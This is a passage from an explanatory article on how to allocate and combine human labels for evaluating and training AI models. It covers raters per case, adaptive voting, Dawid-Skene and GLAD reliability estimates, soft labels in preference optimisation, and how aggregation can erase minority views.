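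Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) compared such splits in *Forest vs Tree*. They used social media comments labelled for toxicity, texts labelled for offensiveness by people from 21 countries, tweets about jobs, and DICES, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety. Trying every split would have taken far more labels than these datasets contain, so they fitted a statistical model to each dataset and used it to simulate raters.

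Each simulated test compared two models, A and B, against the simulated human labels. Model A's answers came from the same distribution as the human ones and model B's from a distorted copy, so A was always the better model. The simulations covered budgets of 100 to 50,000 labels and 1 to 500 raters per case, to find which ways of splitting the budget made A's lead statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

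The table shows the smallest budget that worked and the number of raters per case that gave the clearest result with that budget. Accuracy is how often a model's answer matches the most common human one. Total variation compares the share each answer gets from people with the share it gets from the model. If people split 60 to 40 and the model splits 80 to 20, total variation is 0.2.

| Dataset | Accuracy: labels needed | Accuracy: raters per case | Total variation: labels needed | Total variation: raters per case |
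|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, 5 categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of the study for Google Research, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the customary one to five raters per case are often too few and that reliable results often take more than ten. They recommend adding cases to test whether a model matches the majority vote, and adding raters per case to capture the range of opinion. About 1,000 labels can be enough if they are divided between cases and raters in a way that suits the measure.

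The simulations also show that a compromise between few and many raters per comment can be the worst choice. With 2,500 labels on the toxicity data and a smaller difference between the models, A scored better than B on total variation in 86% of tests with one rater per comment, 78% with five and 87% with 250. On accuracy, that share fell from 86% with one rater to 70% with five and 56% with 25. Part of that fall occurred because the simulation had each model give as many answers per comment as there were raters, and taking the most common answer hid some of B's mistakes.

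The very large panels in the table shouldn't be taken literally. With 120 raters per comment, 1,000 labels cover only about eight comments. The simulator treats comments as interchangeable, but a real test with eight comments would miss most of the topics on which models can fail. The best number of raters also depends on the statistical criterion. For total variation, it fell to between one and eight when the criterion was the narrowest confidence interval instead of the clearest significance test.

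The researchers could not afford to check their results on newly collected labels. Their simulated raters also lack lasting habits, whereas a real rater who is strict about one comment is probably strict about the next. Pandita and Welty (2026) have since begun to model individual raters across cases, in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. In a related simulation of rating scales, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found that even five to ten responses per case were too few for many common measures. Their paper is called *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*

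Small panels can be enough for a simple decision. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a test of whether an AI judge can replace human raters, uses three labels per case and recommends at least 100 cases. Judges that passed with 300 cases usually also passed with about 100.

A majority label may also be the wrong standard. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) recommends scoring a model against one rater at a time, because a panel's majority can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose 95% of people prefer response A in 40 cases and 55% prefer it in another 60. One model picks A only in the 40 clear cases, and the other picks it only in the 60 close ones. The first model scores 40% and the second 60% against the majority of a very large panel. But a person chosen at random would agree with the first model 65% of the time and with the second 35%.

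### From testing to training

Google's study is about telling two finished models apart. In training, a reward model learns from many similar cases at once, so correct labels on some can make up for a wrong label on another. That favours more cases. The formula from *COACT*, which values a label with error rate ε at (1 − 2ε)² of a correct one, shows by how much. With 1,000 labels from raters who are right 70% of the time:

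| Split | Error rate after voting | Value of each case's label | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cases, 1 rater | 30% | 0.16 | 160 |
| 333 cases, 3 raters | 21.6% | 0.32 | 107 |
| 200 cases, 5 raters | 16.3% | 0.45 | 91 |

Having three or five raters vote on each case at least doubles the value of its label, but costs three or five times as much as using one rater. This calculation assumes that errors are random and that new cases cost nothing to collect. A team with only 200 real user questions will run out of cases to label, so extra raters may be the best use of its remaining money.

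Homan and colleagues note that earlier researchers also advised collecting more cases with a single label each for training data. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) reports a similar result for a search model trained on AI labels. For a fixed number of labels, training on many queries with one relevant passage each gave better rankings than training on fewer queries with several. However, the extra labels marked different passages, so they were not repeated judgments of the same passage.

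Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) measured the value of repeated votes more directly in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*. Using stored human emotion labels from three collections of conversations, they predicted one rater's label for a line of dialogue from the other raters' labels. In the first collection, seeing one vote raised the typical probability given to the rater's actual label by 79%, and seeing a second raised it by another 25%. In the third, the gains were only 20% and 7%.

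They also compared spreading a fixed budget of votes evenly over all lines with collecting three votes on some lines and none on the rest. Spreading the votes evenly gave better predictions in all 15 comparisons, 14 of them statistically significant. However, the alternative was extreme, and the test measured how well the votes predicted people's labels for the next line of dialogue, not how well a model trained on the votes would perform.

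Training a model to predict the whole range of opinion takes more raters. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) used sentence pairs for which 100 people had each judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli trained models on the vote shares from smaller groups of these people, then measured how much of the benefit of using all 100 remained. The baseline was a model trained only on majority labels.

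| Raters per case | Benefit for matching the shares of votes | Benefit for spotting contested cases |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Three raters are often enough to show roughly how large the majority is, but they will often miss a minority view. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) measured how far groups of people disagree with each other and found that adding raters beyond about 20 per case brought only small gains. Training Kohli's models on the shares of all 100 votes instead of majority labels did not clearly improve their predictions of the majority answer. Accuracy was 77.8% with vote shares and 76.9% with majority labels, a difference that could be due to chance.

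Kohli kept the number of cases fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the money for extra raters would have been better spent on new cases. None of these studies compared the two options by training a reward model or a policy on preference pairs, so the argument for single labels in training rests on theory and on results from other tasks. Teams have better evidence for adding raters when they use a test set to choose between two models, but only if they want to measure the range of opinion.

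A team that already has several votes per case must also choose how to train on them. In *Quantity vs Quality* (2022), training on the majority label gave better results than training on each vote as a separate example, at every noise level tested. Majority labels suit tasks with one right answer, but when the disagreement itself matters, Kohli's results support keeping each label's share of the votes.

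### Adding raters only where they disagree

Using the same number of raters for every case wastes votes on easy ones. If the first two of three raters agree, the third can't change the majority. Adaptive repetition avoids this by starting with one or two raters and adding more only where the answer is still in doubt. *Learning to Predict the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) described an early version, which stops collecting votes once it can predict the majority with confidence.

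For independent raters who are right 70% of the time, the savings are:

| Rule | Right label | Average votes per case |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask three | 78.4% | 3 |
| Ask two, and a third if they disagree | 78.4% | 2.4 |
| Always ask five | 83.7% | 5 |
| Stop when three votes match | 83.7% | 3.9 |
| Stop when one side leads by two votes | 84.5% | 3.4 |

The second and fourth rules give the same labels as the fixed panels above them. The last rule is slightly more accurate than a panel of five and uses about two-thirds as many votes on average, because it continues past five votes only on the few cases that are still close. A two-vote lead is equally strong evidence however many votes have been cast. If both responses were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds that the leading one is better are (0.7 / 0.3)² to 1, a probability of 84.5%.

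Stricter rules can waste votes on evenly split cases. If the rule requires a lead of four, such a case takes 16 votes on average, and the winner is still a matter of chance. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) therefore sets a maximum number of votes per case. For datasets with fewer cases than available votes, it describes a second method that labels every case once and then gives each remaining vote to whichever case is least certain.

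Both methods treat agreement as a sign that the label is right. When two independent raters who are each right 70% of the time agree, they are wrong in 16% of cases, and a shared bias would raise that figure. An adaptive rule would never send those cases to a third rater, so cases where the first two agree need the same random audit as an AI judge's easy cases. Stopping early also distorts the recorded range of opinion, because a case on which 30% of people dissent will look unanimous after two votes 58% of the time.

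Before anyone votes, a team can also try to predict which cases people will disagree on. Wen and colleagues trained a simple model to estimate how much each extra vote on a line of dialogue would help, and bought votes where the estimate was highest. In two of the three collections, this method did better at every budget than spreading votes evenly. In the third, where the model could barely predict which lines would benefit, the method did worse. Simpler rules based on the uncertainty of a prediction gave mixed results. The researchers recommend testing the predictions on existing labels before relying on them.

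In *Minority Reports*, Liao and colleagues studied the opposite problem of which votes to cancel when a labelling company had already planned 5 to 12 per question. Their data contained about a million answers, 4.2% of which differed from the majority's. Their method uses the image, the rater and the type of question to estimate the chance that the rater's answer will be in the minority. It cancels the vote if that chance is high, the question already has at least three votes, and fewer than 20% of those votes dissent.

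The team tested the method by replaying the stored answers, with no cancellations for the first 36 hours. With hourly updates to the predictions, it cancelled 35% of the votes, saving about 92 hours of work, and left more than 99.9% of the majority labels unchanged. Cancelling the same share of votes at random changed more labels. With daily instead of hourly updates, the method could cancel only about 13% of the votes. At the 35% level, 9 of the 87 raters lost more than half their work, which matters if the company pays by the task.

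The savings would probably be smaller for preference pairs. If raters' errors are independent, three raters who each match the majority 95.8% of the time, as in the driving data, all agree on about 88% of questions, while three raters who are each right 70% of the time all agree on only 37% of pairs. Many fewer pairs would therefore meet the condition for cancelling a vote. Teams that follow the usual RLHF practice of collecting one label per pair have no repeated votes to cancel. The 99.9% figure measures how well the method reproduces the original majority vote, including any mistakes the raters shared.

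## Combining the votes of raters who differ in reliability

A majority vote gives a careful rater and a careless one the same say. Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time picks response A, and two raters who are each right 60% of the time pick B. The majority label is B. But if both responses were equally likely to be better beforehand, and the raters make mistakes independently, the odds in favour of A are

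(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.144 / 0.036 = 4 to 1

so A is the better response with a probability of 80%. Over many cases, a majority vote of these three raters would be right 79% of the time, which is worse than the best rater alone.

A weighted vote gives more reliable raters more influence. A rater who is right with probability q gets a weight of log(q / (1 − q)), and the side with the larger total wins. The weight is 2.20 for a rater who is right 90% of the time, 0.41 at 60% and zero at 50%, so at least six 60% raters would have to agree to outvote one 90% rater.

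The team rarely knows q, but it can estimate q roughly with gold items, which are cases with a trusted answer. A rater who gets 80 out of 100 gold items right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 71% to 87%.

### Estimating reliability without the right answers

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had this problem with patient records. Several doctors had taken down the same patient's history, their versions differed, and nobody knew the true answers. If the true answers were known, one could count each doctor's mistakes, and if the error rates were known, one could work out the most likely answers. Dawid and Skene's method starts from a guess and alternates between the two:

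1. Take the majority label of each case as a first guess.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy by comparing their votes with the current labels.
3. Use the accuracies to calculate how probable each label is for each case.
4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the labels, and stop when the numbers settle.

The table shows one round for ten cases and five raters.

| Case | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Majority | After one round |
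|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | B | A | A | A, 97% |
| 2 | B | B | B | A | A | B | B, 97% |
| 3 | A | A | B | A | B | A | A, 97% |
| 4 | B | B | A | B | B | B | B, 99% |
| 5 | A | A | A | B | A | A | A, 99% |
| 6 | B | B | B | B | A | B | B, 99% |
| 7 | A | A | A | A | A | A | A, 99.9% |
| 8 | B | B | B | B | B | B | B, 99.9% |
| 9 | A | A | A | A | A | A | A, 99.9% |
| 10 | A | A | B | B | B | B | A, 86% |

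Raters 1 and 2 match the majority in nine of the ten cases, so the odds that one of their votes is right are 9 to 1. Raters 3, 4 and 5 match it in seven, which gives odds of 7 to 3. In case 10, raters 1 and 2 vote for A and the other three vote for B. Multiplying the odds for each side's votes gives 81 for A and 12.7 for B. The combined odds are therefore 6.4 to 1 in favour of A, and the label changes from B to A.

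In the next round, case 10 counts as 0.86 of a correct answer for Raters 1 and 2 and as 0.14 for the others. The estimated accuracies move to 98% and 62%, and the odds for A in case 10 rise to about 400 to 1. Ten cases are far too few to justify those odds. The method treats each estimated accuracy as exact, and it assumes that raters err independently given the true label, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes as the model's key assumption. If Raters 1 and 2 agree because they share a bias, their agreement still raises their estimated accuracy.

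The example uses one accuracy per rater. The full method gives each rater a confusion matrix, which has a row for each true label and a column for each label the rater might give. Measured against the majority labels, Rater 3's matrix is:

| | Rater 3 votes A | Rater 3 votes B |
|---|---|---|
| True label A | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| True label B | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Rater 3 leans towards B, so a vote for A is the stronger evidence. It multiplies the odds for A by 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, while a vote for B multiplies the odds for B by 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. With C_j as the matrix of rater j and π_t as the share of all cases whose true label is t, step 3 becomes

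P(true label is t) ∝ π_t × Π C_j(t, the vote of rater j)

where the product runs over everyone who voted on the case. The method estimates π_t too, as the average probability of label t over all cases.

Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), give an example in which two raters choose label 1 and a third, who is the most accurate, chooses label 2. Only 20% of cases have label 1. Each label's frequency is multiplied by the probability of each rater's choice if that label is correct. This gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for label 1 and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for label 2, so the majority's choice has only a 0.11 probability of being correct. If the two labels were equally common, that probability would still be only 0.34.

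A rater who doesn't try might vote A 90% of the time, whatever the true answer is. The two rows of their matrix are then identical, so their votes cancel out of the calculation. A rater who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, because the method learns to reverse their votes.

Estimates based on small counts can be too extreme. Rater 1 never voted B when the majority label was A, so the estimated probability of that mistake is zero, and a single later B vote from Rater 1 would rule out A however many others chose it. Most versions therefore add small made-up counts to each cell. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which used two language models as raters, added 2 for correct answers and 0.5 for each kind of mistake. Adding these to Rater 1's five correct answers out of five would give 7 out of 7.5, or 93%.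 The study also started the estimate from 400 human gold labels, which are particularly useful with only two raters because there is no third vote to settle disagreements.

### Allowing for hard cases

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that a rater is equally accurate on every case with the same true label. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), drop that assumption. In their model, GLAD, the chance that a rater labels a case correctly is

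1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the rater's skill and β is how easy the case is. A rater with α = 2 is right 88% of the time when β = 1 and 60% of the time when β = 0.2. For a rater with α = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 52%. The same alternating procedure estimates the skills, the difficulties and the labels together.

If both labels were equally likely beforehand, the difficulty of a case affects which label wins only by changing the estimates of the raters' skill. The log odds for A are β times the difference between the total skill of those who voted A and the total skill of those who voted B. A harder case has a lower β, which makes the result less certain but can't reverse it.

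A simulation by Whitehill and colleagues illustrates this. Fifty simulated raters labelled 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard. Everyone was right on the easy images. On the hard ones, good raters were right 95% of the time and bad raters 54%. Majority vote mislabelled 11.2% of the images, Dawid-Skene 8.4% and GLAD 4.5%. (The paper gives the ratio of good raters to bad as 25 to 1, but with so many good raters a majority vote would hardly ever be wrong, so the ratio is probably the other way round.)

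A bad rater looks 77% accurate and a good one 97.5% when easy and hard images are pooled, so Dawid-Skene gives the good rater about three times the weight of the bad one. The weights matter only on the hard images, where the good rater should get about 18 times the weight.

To test GLAD on human ratings, researchers had 20 online raters judge whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78.1% of the photographs, while the majority vote matched the experts on 71.9%, a difference of ten photographs. The researchers did not run Dawid-Skene on these ratings, so the gain may come from weighting the raters and not from modelling difficulty. In preference data the hard cases are mostly near-ties, and a rater who happens to get many of them will look worse than one who doesn't.

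### Keeping the split as a soft label

Both models assume that each case has one right label. If 100 raters, each right 70% of the time, split 60 to 40, the odds that the larger side is right are (0.7 / 0.3)²⁰, or more than 20 million to one. That answer is sensible if the raters are checking a fact. If they are choosing between two wedding toasts, the useful number is 0.6, the share who preferred the more popular toast.

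A soft label keeps the vote share as the training target instead of rounding it to 1 or 0. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when experts persistently disagree, the distribution of votes describes the case far better than any single vote. But Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that some labels have no stable preference behind them. If so, neither a weighted vote nor a vote share can recover one.

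With a target p, the penalty on the reward model, or on the policy in DPO, is

−p × log s − (1 − p) × log(1 − s)

where s is the probability the model gives to the response that most raters preferred. The size of each correction is proportional to p − s, so training on a pair stops pulling when s reaches p. Five votes can be noisy, so Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, move the target towards one half. With v₁ votes for one response and v₂ for the other, they use

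p = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

and set c to 1. The table compares the options for a model that starts at s = 0.5.

| Target | Votes | p | First correction | Reward difference where the pull ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 3–2 or 5–0 | 1 | 0.5 | Never ends |
| Vote share | 3–2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| Vote share | 5–0 | 1 | 0.5 | Never ends |
| VPO | 3–2 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| VPO | 5–0 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 1.79 |

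With either kind of soft label, the gradient from a 3–2 vote is one-fifth as large as the gradient from a 5–0 vote at the start of training. VPO also gives a single vote (p = 0.67) more weight than a 3–2 split, and it keeps the gap between the two rewards from growing without limit, even when the vote is unanimous.

Cho and colleagues tested VPO with DPO on Reddit comments, using each comment's score (upvotes minus downvotes, plus one) as its number of votes. Reddit users vote on comments one at a time, so these scores only approximate a panel's votes on a pair. An AI judge compared the trained policies with the starting model. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, ordinary DPO won 32.7% of comparisons on new prompts and VPO won 55.4%. But a version of DPO that assumed the same 30% error rate for every pair won 52.1%, so most of the gain came from treating every label as uncertain. With a smaller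 model, VPO won 57.1% and DPO won 55.9%, a difference within the margin of error.

Results for reward models are also mixed. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on the majority labels or the vote shares from human judgements. On the benchmark RewardBench, majority labels gave higher accuracy when the training data came from the dataset MultiPref (75.9% against 71.7%), but vote shares gave higher accuracy when it came from HelpSteer3 (79.4% against 77.7%). Vote shares also did slightly better on a second benchmark with both datasets.

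The difference was clearer when Fang and colleagues used the MultiPref reward models to train policies. The policy trained with the majority-label model soon got worse, according to an AI judge, because it learned to exploit the reward model's errors. Majority labels produce larger reward differences, which may give a policy more to exploit.

Vote shares from only a few raters are crude training targets because a small group often misses a minority view. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) tested an alternative on image labels. It trained a model on one recorded vote per image at a time, cycling through each image's votes over successive passes. This model did better than one trained on vote shares when there were few votes per image, but the methods did equally well with the full set of votes.

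### Reliability estimates in preference training

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied Dawid-Skene to preference pairs. Their method, RGPO (reliability-guided preference optimization), runs Dawid-Skene with three possible labels: A, B and tie. It discards the pairs whose most likely label is a tie and keeps the most likely label for the rest. It then gives each pair a weight in training:

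weight = ½ × (1 + tanh(1 − H))

H is the entropy, in bits, of the votes for A and B, with votes weighted by rater reliability. If five raters are equally reliable, a pair with a 3–2 vote has a weight of 0.51 and a pair with a 5–0 vote has a weight of 0.88. Soft labels distinguish between these pairs much more strongly. The target also stays at 1, so a 3–2 pair still pushes the policy towards complete certainty, though more slowly.

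The main test used MultiPref, which has 10,461 preference pairs with four labels each, from 227 raters. The table shows how often an AI judge chose the policy's answers over those of an older GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled, which means they correct for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard consists of 500 difficult user requests.

| Policy and training method | AlpacaEval 2, standard | AlpacaEval 2, with RGPO | Arena-Hard, standard | Arena-Hard, with RGPO |
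|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 35.55% | 38.30% | 43.70% | 46.60% |
| Llama-3-8B, SimPO | 60.45% | 63.29% | 36.10% | 37.60% |
| Llama-3-8B, IPO | 42.04% | 42.94% | 51.90% | 53.10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 50.82% | 51.95% | 78.20% | 77.10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SimPO | 73.09% | 80.05% | 82.80% | 85.20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IPO | 54.56% | 55.82% | 81.30% | 80.90% |

RGPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score in all six comparisons, but on Arena-Hard two of the three Qwen policies did slightly worse with it. With 500 requests, a fall of 1.1 points could easily be due to chance, and so could several of the smaller gains.

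To see which part of RGPO helped, the researchers removed each part in turn from the Llama policy trained with DPO. With Dawid-Skene labels but no training weights, the policy scored 37.48% on AlpacaEval 2, about two-thirds of the way from plain DPO to full RGPO. With the weights but no reliability estimates, it scored 35.77%, barely above plain DPO, and its Arena-Hard score of 42.50% was below plain DPO's.

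However, the Dawid-Skene step both changes some labels and discards many more pairs than simple voting does. Simple voting produced ties on 12.27% of the pairs and Dawid-Skene on 29.03%, so RGPO trained on about 7,400 pairs and plain DPO on about 9,200. The benefit may come from better labels, from leaving out contested pairs, or from both. The paper also reports that RGPO cut training time by 19% and attributes this to RGPO's handling of noise, but a training set that is 19% smaller would explain the reduction just as well.

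The researchers tried to rule out a simple filtering effect by removing the labels that raters had marked as "not confident" or "random guess". DPO on the remaining labels reached 36.08% on AlpacaEval 2 and 45.20% on Arena-Hard, both below RGPO. But this filter removed only 1,712 of 41,844 labels (4%), while RGPO discarded an additional 17% of the pairs. A fairer comparison would drop as many pairs as RGPO did, starting with those that had the closest votes.

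Another of the paper's tests suggests that much of the gain could be noise. When the researchers varied how strongly agreement counts in the weight formula, the AlpacaEval 2 score moved between 36.07% and 39.08% with no clear trend. That 3.01-point spread is larger than RGPO's whole gain of 2.75 points. The highest score came from the setting that made the weights most nearly equal, which makes it doubtful that the weights matter much.

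Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, also tested reliability estimates on MultiPref, but their method compares each rater with the policy in training instead of with other raters. If the policy gives the rater's choice a probability p, and the rater's estimated reliability is η, the probability that the label is correct is

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

If the policy gives the rater's choice a 30% chance of being the better response, the probability w that the label is correct is 79% for a rater with a reliability of 0.9 and 39% for one with a reliability of 0.6. Training uses w as a soft label, so in the second case it pulls the policy mostly towards the response the rater rejected. A rater's reliability is the average w over all their labels, and the method keeps updating it during training.

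With this method, the length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B. Cao and colleagues also trained both models on labels without rater identities, as if one rater had given them all, and the scores rose by 3.3 and 7.0 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from treating individual labels as less reliable when they are implausible under the policy, rather than from knowing which rater gave them. This is risky if the policy is wrong, because the method will then treat raters who contradict the policy as unreliable. The researchers acknowledge that the method could fail with a badly misaligned starting model.

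### When reliability estimates fail

Dawid-Skene requires knowing which labels came from the same person. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated all the labels listed first for each case as coming from one rater, all those listed second as coming from another, and so on. If the positions were random, each of these "raters" would be a mixture of the whole pool, their scores would be about equal, and a weighted vote would reduce to a majority vote. The scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699, so the positions do seem to carry some information, but it can't be traced to particular people. Where raters are identified, a team can check whether their scores are stable by estimating each rater's score separately from two halves of their labels. If the two scores are unrelated across raters, the estimates aren't measuring a lasting trait.

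Raters also need to label some of the same cases. If each case has only one label, that label is always the majority, so every rater starts with a score of 100%. If raters in two offices never label the same cases, each person's score depends only on colleagues in the same office, so a 70% in one can't be compared with a 70% in the other. Comparing raters with the policy, as RE-PO does, removes the need for shared cases but makes the scores depend on the policy's judgement.

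The number of labels per rater matters because each confusion matrix has several entries to estimate. According to *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014), a full matrix for L possible labels has L × (L − 1) free numbers, so each rater needs six when the labels are A, B and tie. MultiPref's average of 184 labels per rater is plenty, but the labels are unevenly spread. Most raters scored between 0.5 and 0.8, while a few scored below 0.4, and most of those low scorers had labelled very few cases. A low score on so few cases can be bad luck, since a rater who is right 70% of the time has an 8% chance of getting at most one of four cases right.

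RGPO scores raters by averaging their accuracy over the three true labels, so a rater who always picks the better response but never declares a tie can't score above 0.67. A team that dismissed everyone with a low score would lose some good raters.

One remedy is to pull each rater's estimated accuracy towards the pool's average. If that average is 70%, the team can add ten imaginary labels to each rater's record, seven of them right. A rater with one right answer out of four then gets 8/14, or 57%, instead of 25%. A rater with 25 right out of 100 gets 32/110, or 29%, which is still far below average. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) similarly reduces Dawid-Skene's tendency to overfit by letting raters share part or all of a confusion matrix. A low score based on hundreds of labels is more informative, but the rater may hold a minority view rather than be careless.

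Finally, most of the votes have to be better than chance. If the true labels were all reversed and every rater's accuracy changed from q to 1 − q, the same votes would be equally likely. Dawid-Skene chooses between these two explanations by starting from the majority vote. If a shared bias makes most votes on one kind of question wrong, the method will assign high probability to the wrong labels for those questions.

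A team can detect this failure with 50 gold items, because most of the method's labels for them would be wrong. Whitehill and colleagues show that a team can also hold the known labels fixed in the model, which helps to estimate the raters' skills and breaks the symmetry between the two versions.

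## When raters disagree without being wrong

Dawid-Skene and majority voting estimate one right label for each item. On questions of taste or values, this can erase a view that nobody has shown to be mistaken. Suppose 100 raters compare two replies to someone deciding whether to move an elderly parent into a care home. Reply A recommends the move, and reply B recommends care within the family. Eighty raters belong to group 1 and 20 to group 2, which might be an age group or a religious community.

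| | Prefer A | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (80 raters) | 52 | 28 |
| Group 2 (20 raters) | 2 | 18 |
| Everyone | 54 | 46 |

A wins with 54 votes, although 90% of group 2 rejects it, and the majority label doesn't show that. If panels of five were drawn at random from a large pool with this make-up, a third of them would include nobody from group 2. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) therefore argues that recruiting a diverse pool is not enough if the team then aggregates the labels. It adds that crowdsourcing platforms often let one person label as many cases as they like, so a dataset may mostly reflect its busiest raters.

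### How a reliability score penalizes dissent

Weighting the votes by reliability can make matters worse. *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes the usual Dawid-Skene score as the estimated chance that a rater gives the label the method has inferred to be true. Suppose the two groups split as they did over the care home on a fifth of cases, and on the rest every rater picks the better response 80% of the time. Group 1 then matches the inferred labels 77% of the time and group 2 only 66%. A group 2 vote gets little more than half the weight of a group 1 vote, and A's share of the weighted vote rises from 54% to 58%. If the team dismisses everyone who scores below 70%, it loses most of group 2 and A's share approaches 65%.

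If every case splits this way, members of group 2 match the majority label only 10% of the time. Dawid-Skene treats them as reliably wrong and reverses their votes, so their 18 votes for B become evidence for A. Group 2 would then supply 70% of the evidence for A.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated a similar pool of 150 raters, split 80 to 20, with five votes on each of 500 cases. As the groups disagreed on more cases, majority voting, Dawid-Skene and three related methods became steadily worse at recovering the smaller group's answers, inevitably, because one label per case can't match two groups that disagree. The reliability scores also became less accurate. Those from MACE, a method that estimates how often each rater answers without trying, correlated only 0.58 with the raters' true reliability.

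NUTMEG infers a separate label for each group and scores raters against their own group's label, which raised the correlation to 0.81. In the care home example, members of group 2 would match their group's label 90% of the time and members of group 1 only 65%. But NUTMEG assumes each group has one right answer, so it would treat the 28 members of group 1 who prefer B as careless. It also needs enough votes from each group. With five votes per case, it was 92% accurate for a group that made up 30% of the pool, but for a group that made up only 10%, it would have needed more than 15 votes per case.

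### Who disagrees, and about what

How often real raters divide along group lines is a separate question. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, recruited 123 people of various ages and races in the United States. They all judged the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The team dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast. Of the remaining 104 raters' judgments, about 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

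Some racial groups agreed among themselves more than others did, but which group agreed most depended on the measure. The gap between the crowd and the experts was clearer, with the crowd's majority label differing from a safety expert's label on 34% of the conversations. In most of those, the expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe". The experts may have noticed harms that the crowd missed or applied a stricter standard.

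A majority of "safe" votes can also hide a group's objections. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modelled when each demographic group calls a case unsafe. For most groups, it found rules that picked out cases the group considered unsafe but the majority had labelled safe. The models could only learn reasons for calling a case unsafe, so they would have missed groups that were more permissive than the majority.

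The 19 dropped raters made DICES useful for another test. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, applied three reliability scores to DICES and to a survey of crowdworkers, two datasets that still included known bad raters. When they removed more than about 5% of the raters, the average answers drifted away from those of the genuine raters, because the scores often removed people who disagreed. Most of the bad raters looked like everyone else. Those who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time, and a person who always clicks the most common answer can agree with the majority more often than a careful dissenter does. (This result is partly built in, because giving every conversation the same label was one reason for dropping a rater from DICES.)

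*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) measured how well majority labels represent individual raters by calculating Cohen's kappa between each rater's labels and the majority's for hate speech, sentiment and six emotions. For disgust, 27 of the 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3, and for sentiment about a third of the 1,481 raters had very low agreement with the majority. These results probably overstate how well the majority represents raters, since each rater's own vote counted towards the majority and most texts had only three or four votes.

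Raters' backgrounds explained little of this disagreement. On sentiment, the average kappa was 0.42 for white raters and 0.37 for Black raters. This difference is statistically significant but only about a fifth of the typical spread within either group. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant.

*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed four datasets of offensive or hateful language, using up to 19 facts about each rater and more than 300 features of each text. In two of the datasets, no background characteristic had a clear effect by itself once the analysis allowed for some raters being stricter than others. Most of the clear effects came from the wording, and some appeared only when wording and rater characteristics were considered together. In one dataset, hateful words raised older raters' ratings more than younger raters'. When the researchers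 split one dataset's raters into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

A team therefore can't infer people's answers from their demographic group, and the right people to ask depend on the case. Maurer and colleagues suggest having many women from different backgrounds judge texts that contain slurs against women. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024) turns this idea into a rule for choosing raters as well as cases. On DICES and one other dataset, this represented minority opinions better than choosing only the cases. None of these studies used preference pairs, and people may disagree less about two acceptable responses than about an insult.

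### Methods that keep both answers

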